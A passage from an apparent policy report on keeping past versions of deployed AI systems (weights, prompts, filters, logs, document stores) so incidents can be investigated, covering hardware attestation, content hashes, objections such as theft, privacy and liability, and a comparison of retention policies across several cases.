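Listing the parts separately helps the investigator compare configurations. If the whole configuration had a single hash, even a trivial change to the server program would change it, and the investigator could not tell whether the weights had changed too.

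In the pharmacy case, the signed input would include the pharmacy's instructions and the passages it retrieved from the leaflet. If the pharmacy later handed over an altered version of those instructions, its hash would not match. But the customer saw only the conversation, so the pharmacy would have to save the full input for anyone to make this check.

#### What has to be trusted

Ristea and Mavroudis assume that the provider sets up the protected environment correctly, operates it honestly, and can't later tamper with signed answers undetected. The method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system, because the provider could then certify anything. Investigators also have to trust the hardware maker. If these assumptions hold, the method can reveal routine updates, differences between regions, and deliberate attempts to hide a change, because each configuration produces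 a different report.

The main practical obstacle is cost. A commercial service would need suitable hardware, extensive engineering and a key management system, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs that could let a provider prove it used a model with a particular hash without revealing the model.

#### Replicate's content hashes

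Replicate, the hosting company that identifies deployments by content hashes, already uses part of this method commercially. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this shows fixed versions are technically feasible. Replicate provides the hash from the first step above and keeps the version available, but does not provide the signed reports and answers.

A permanent identifier does not guarantee that the file behind it will remain available. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that in 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad from a public software library broke thousands of programs that relied on it. The programs still referred to the package by name but could no longer download it. Similarly, an investigator with a signed answer from a deleted model could identify the model but not run it.

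### Objections to keeping old versions

#### Theft and misuse

Each stored model is another file that someone could steal. But the newest model is usually the most valuable, and a company has to keep it connected to its servers anyway. The company can encrypt older models, store them offline and require two people to unlock them. These measures may not be enough for a model that the company withdrew because it was dangerous, since a thief who took only the weights would have the model without the filters that had restrained it. The company could keep such a model under stricter security, or delete it once any investigation had ended.

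#### Personal data

Weights and system prompts usually contain far less about customers than logs do, so a company can keep them for much longer, although models sometimes memorise personal details from their training material. Logs pose a greater privacy risk, which a company would limit by keeping them for a short period by default and extending it only for conversations connected to an incident. Ezell and colleagues also suggest removing sensitive details from incident reports while keeping fuller logs for investigators.

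Some customers have agreements that prevent the provider from storing any of their data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict conditions for granting such agreements could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

#### Trade secrets

A company may reasonably refuse to give an outsider its model weights or filter code. An investigator who works on the company's premises can test them without taking a copy, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm some facts without revealing the files. The public would still have to rely on the few people with access, and regulators may lack the expertise to do the work well. Publishing part of the findings, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, would let others check at least some of the reasoning.

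#### Delay

Archiving each release in advance avoids most of the delay that copying could cause in an emergency. The company may still have to copy the document store and any agents' memories, which change every day. If people are in immediate danger and the copy would take hours, the company can disconnect the faulty system first, then copy it before changing anything. Disconnecting it interrupts the service for customers but doesn't expose them to further harm.

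#### Legal exposure

An archived model can help a plaintiff prove that a product was defective, so lawyers may advise a company to delete old versions on a regular schedule. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents. A company that keeps its versions voluntarily may have more evidence against it than a competitor that deletes its own. The EU's new liability rules reduce that disadvantage, because a company may need the old version to defend itself. A legal duty for all providers to keep versions would largely remove the disadvantage.

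### Choosing how long to keep versions

A company could keep every version indefinitely, keep each one for a fixed period after replacing it, or make a copy only when it learns of an incident. These policies would have had different results in three of the cases described earlier.

| Case | Keep everything | Keep for one year | Copy after learning of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pharmacy case, discovered after three days | Kept | Kept | Kept, if staff copy the system before patching it |
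| Adam Raine's death, with a lawsuit about four months later | Kept | Kept when the family sued | Versions already replaced would be lost, if the lawsuit was the first notice |
| Benavides crash, with a request for data four years later | Kept | Lost, unless the company extended the period | Kept, because the car reported the crash within minutes |

Copying a deployed version only after an incident is the cheapest policy, but it depends on the company learning of the harm before the next update. It works best for sudden events such as car crashes, and badly for harm that develops over months of conversation or for faults like those in Claude in 2025, which users complained about for weeks before Anthropic understood what was wrong.

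A fixed period gives people time to notice and report such harm. One year would be enough for many cases, but lawsuits often take longer, so the company would have to extend the period whenever it received a credible report of serious harm. Together, these two rules would have preserved the software in all three cases.

Keeping every version of the weights, prompts and filters is probably simplest. Storing even a very large model costs $46 a month, so the staff time spent deciding which versions to delete could cost more than storing them. Logs contain personal data, so a fixed retention period with extensions suits them better. Document stores and agents' memories change too often for a company to keep every state, so it would need to copy them regularly and make an extra copy as soon as it learned of an incident.
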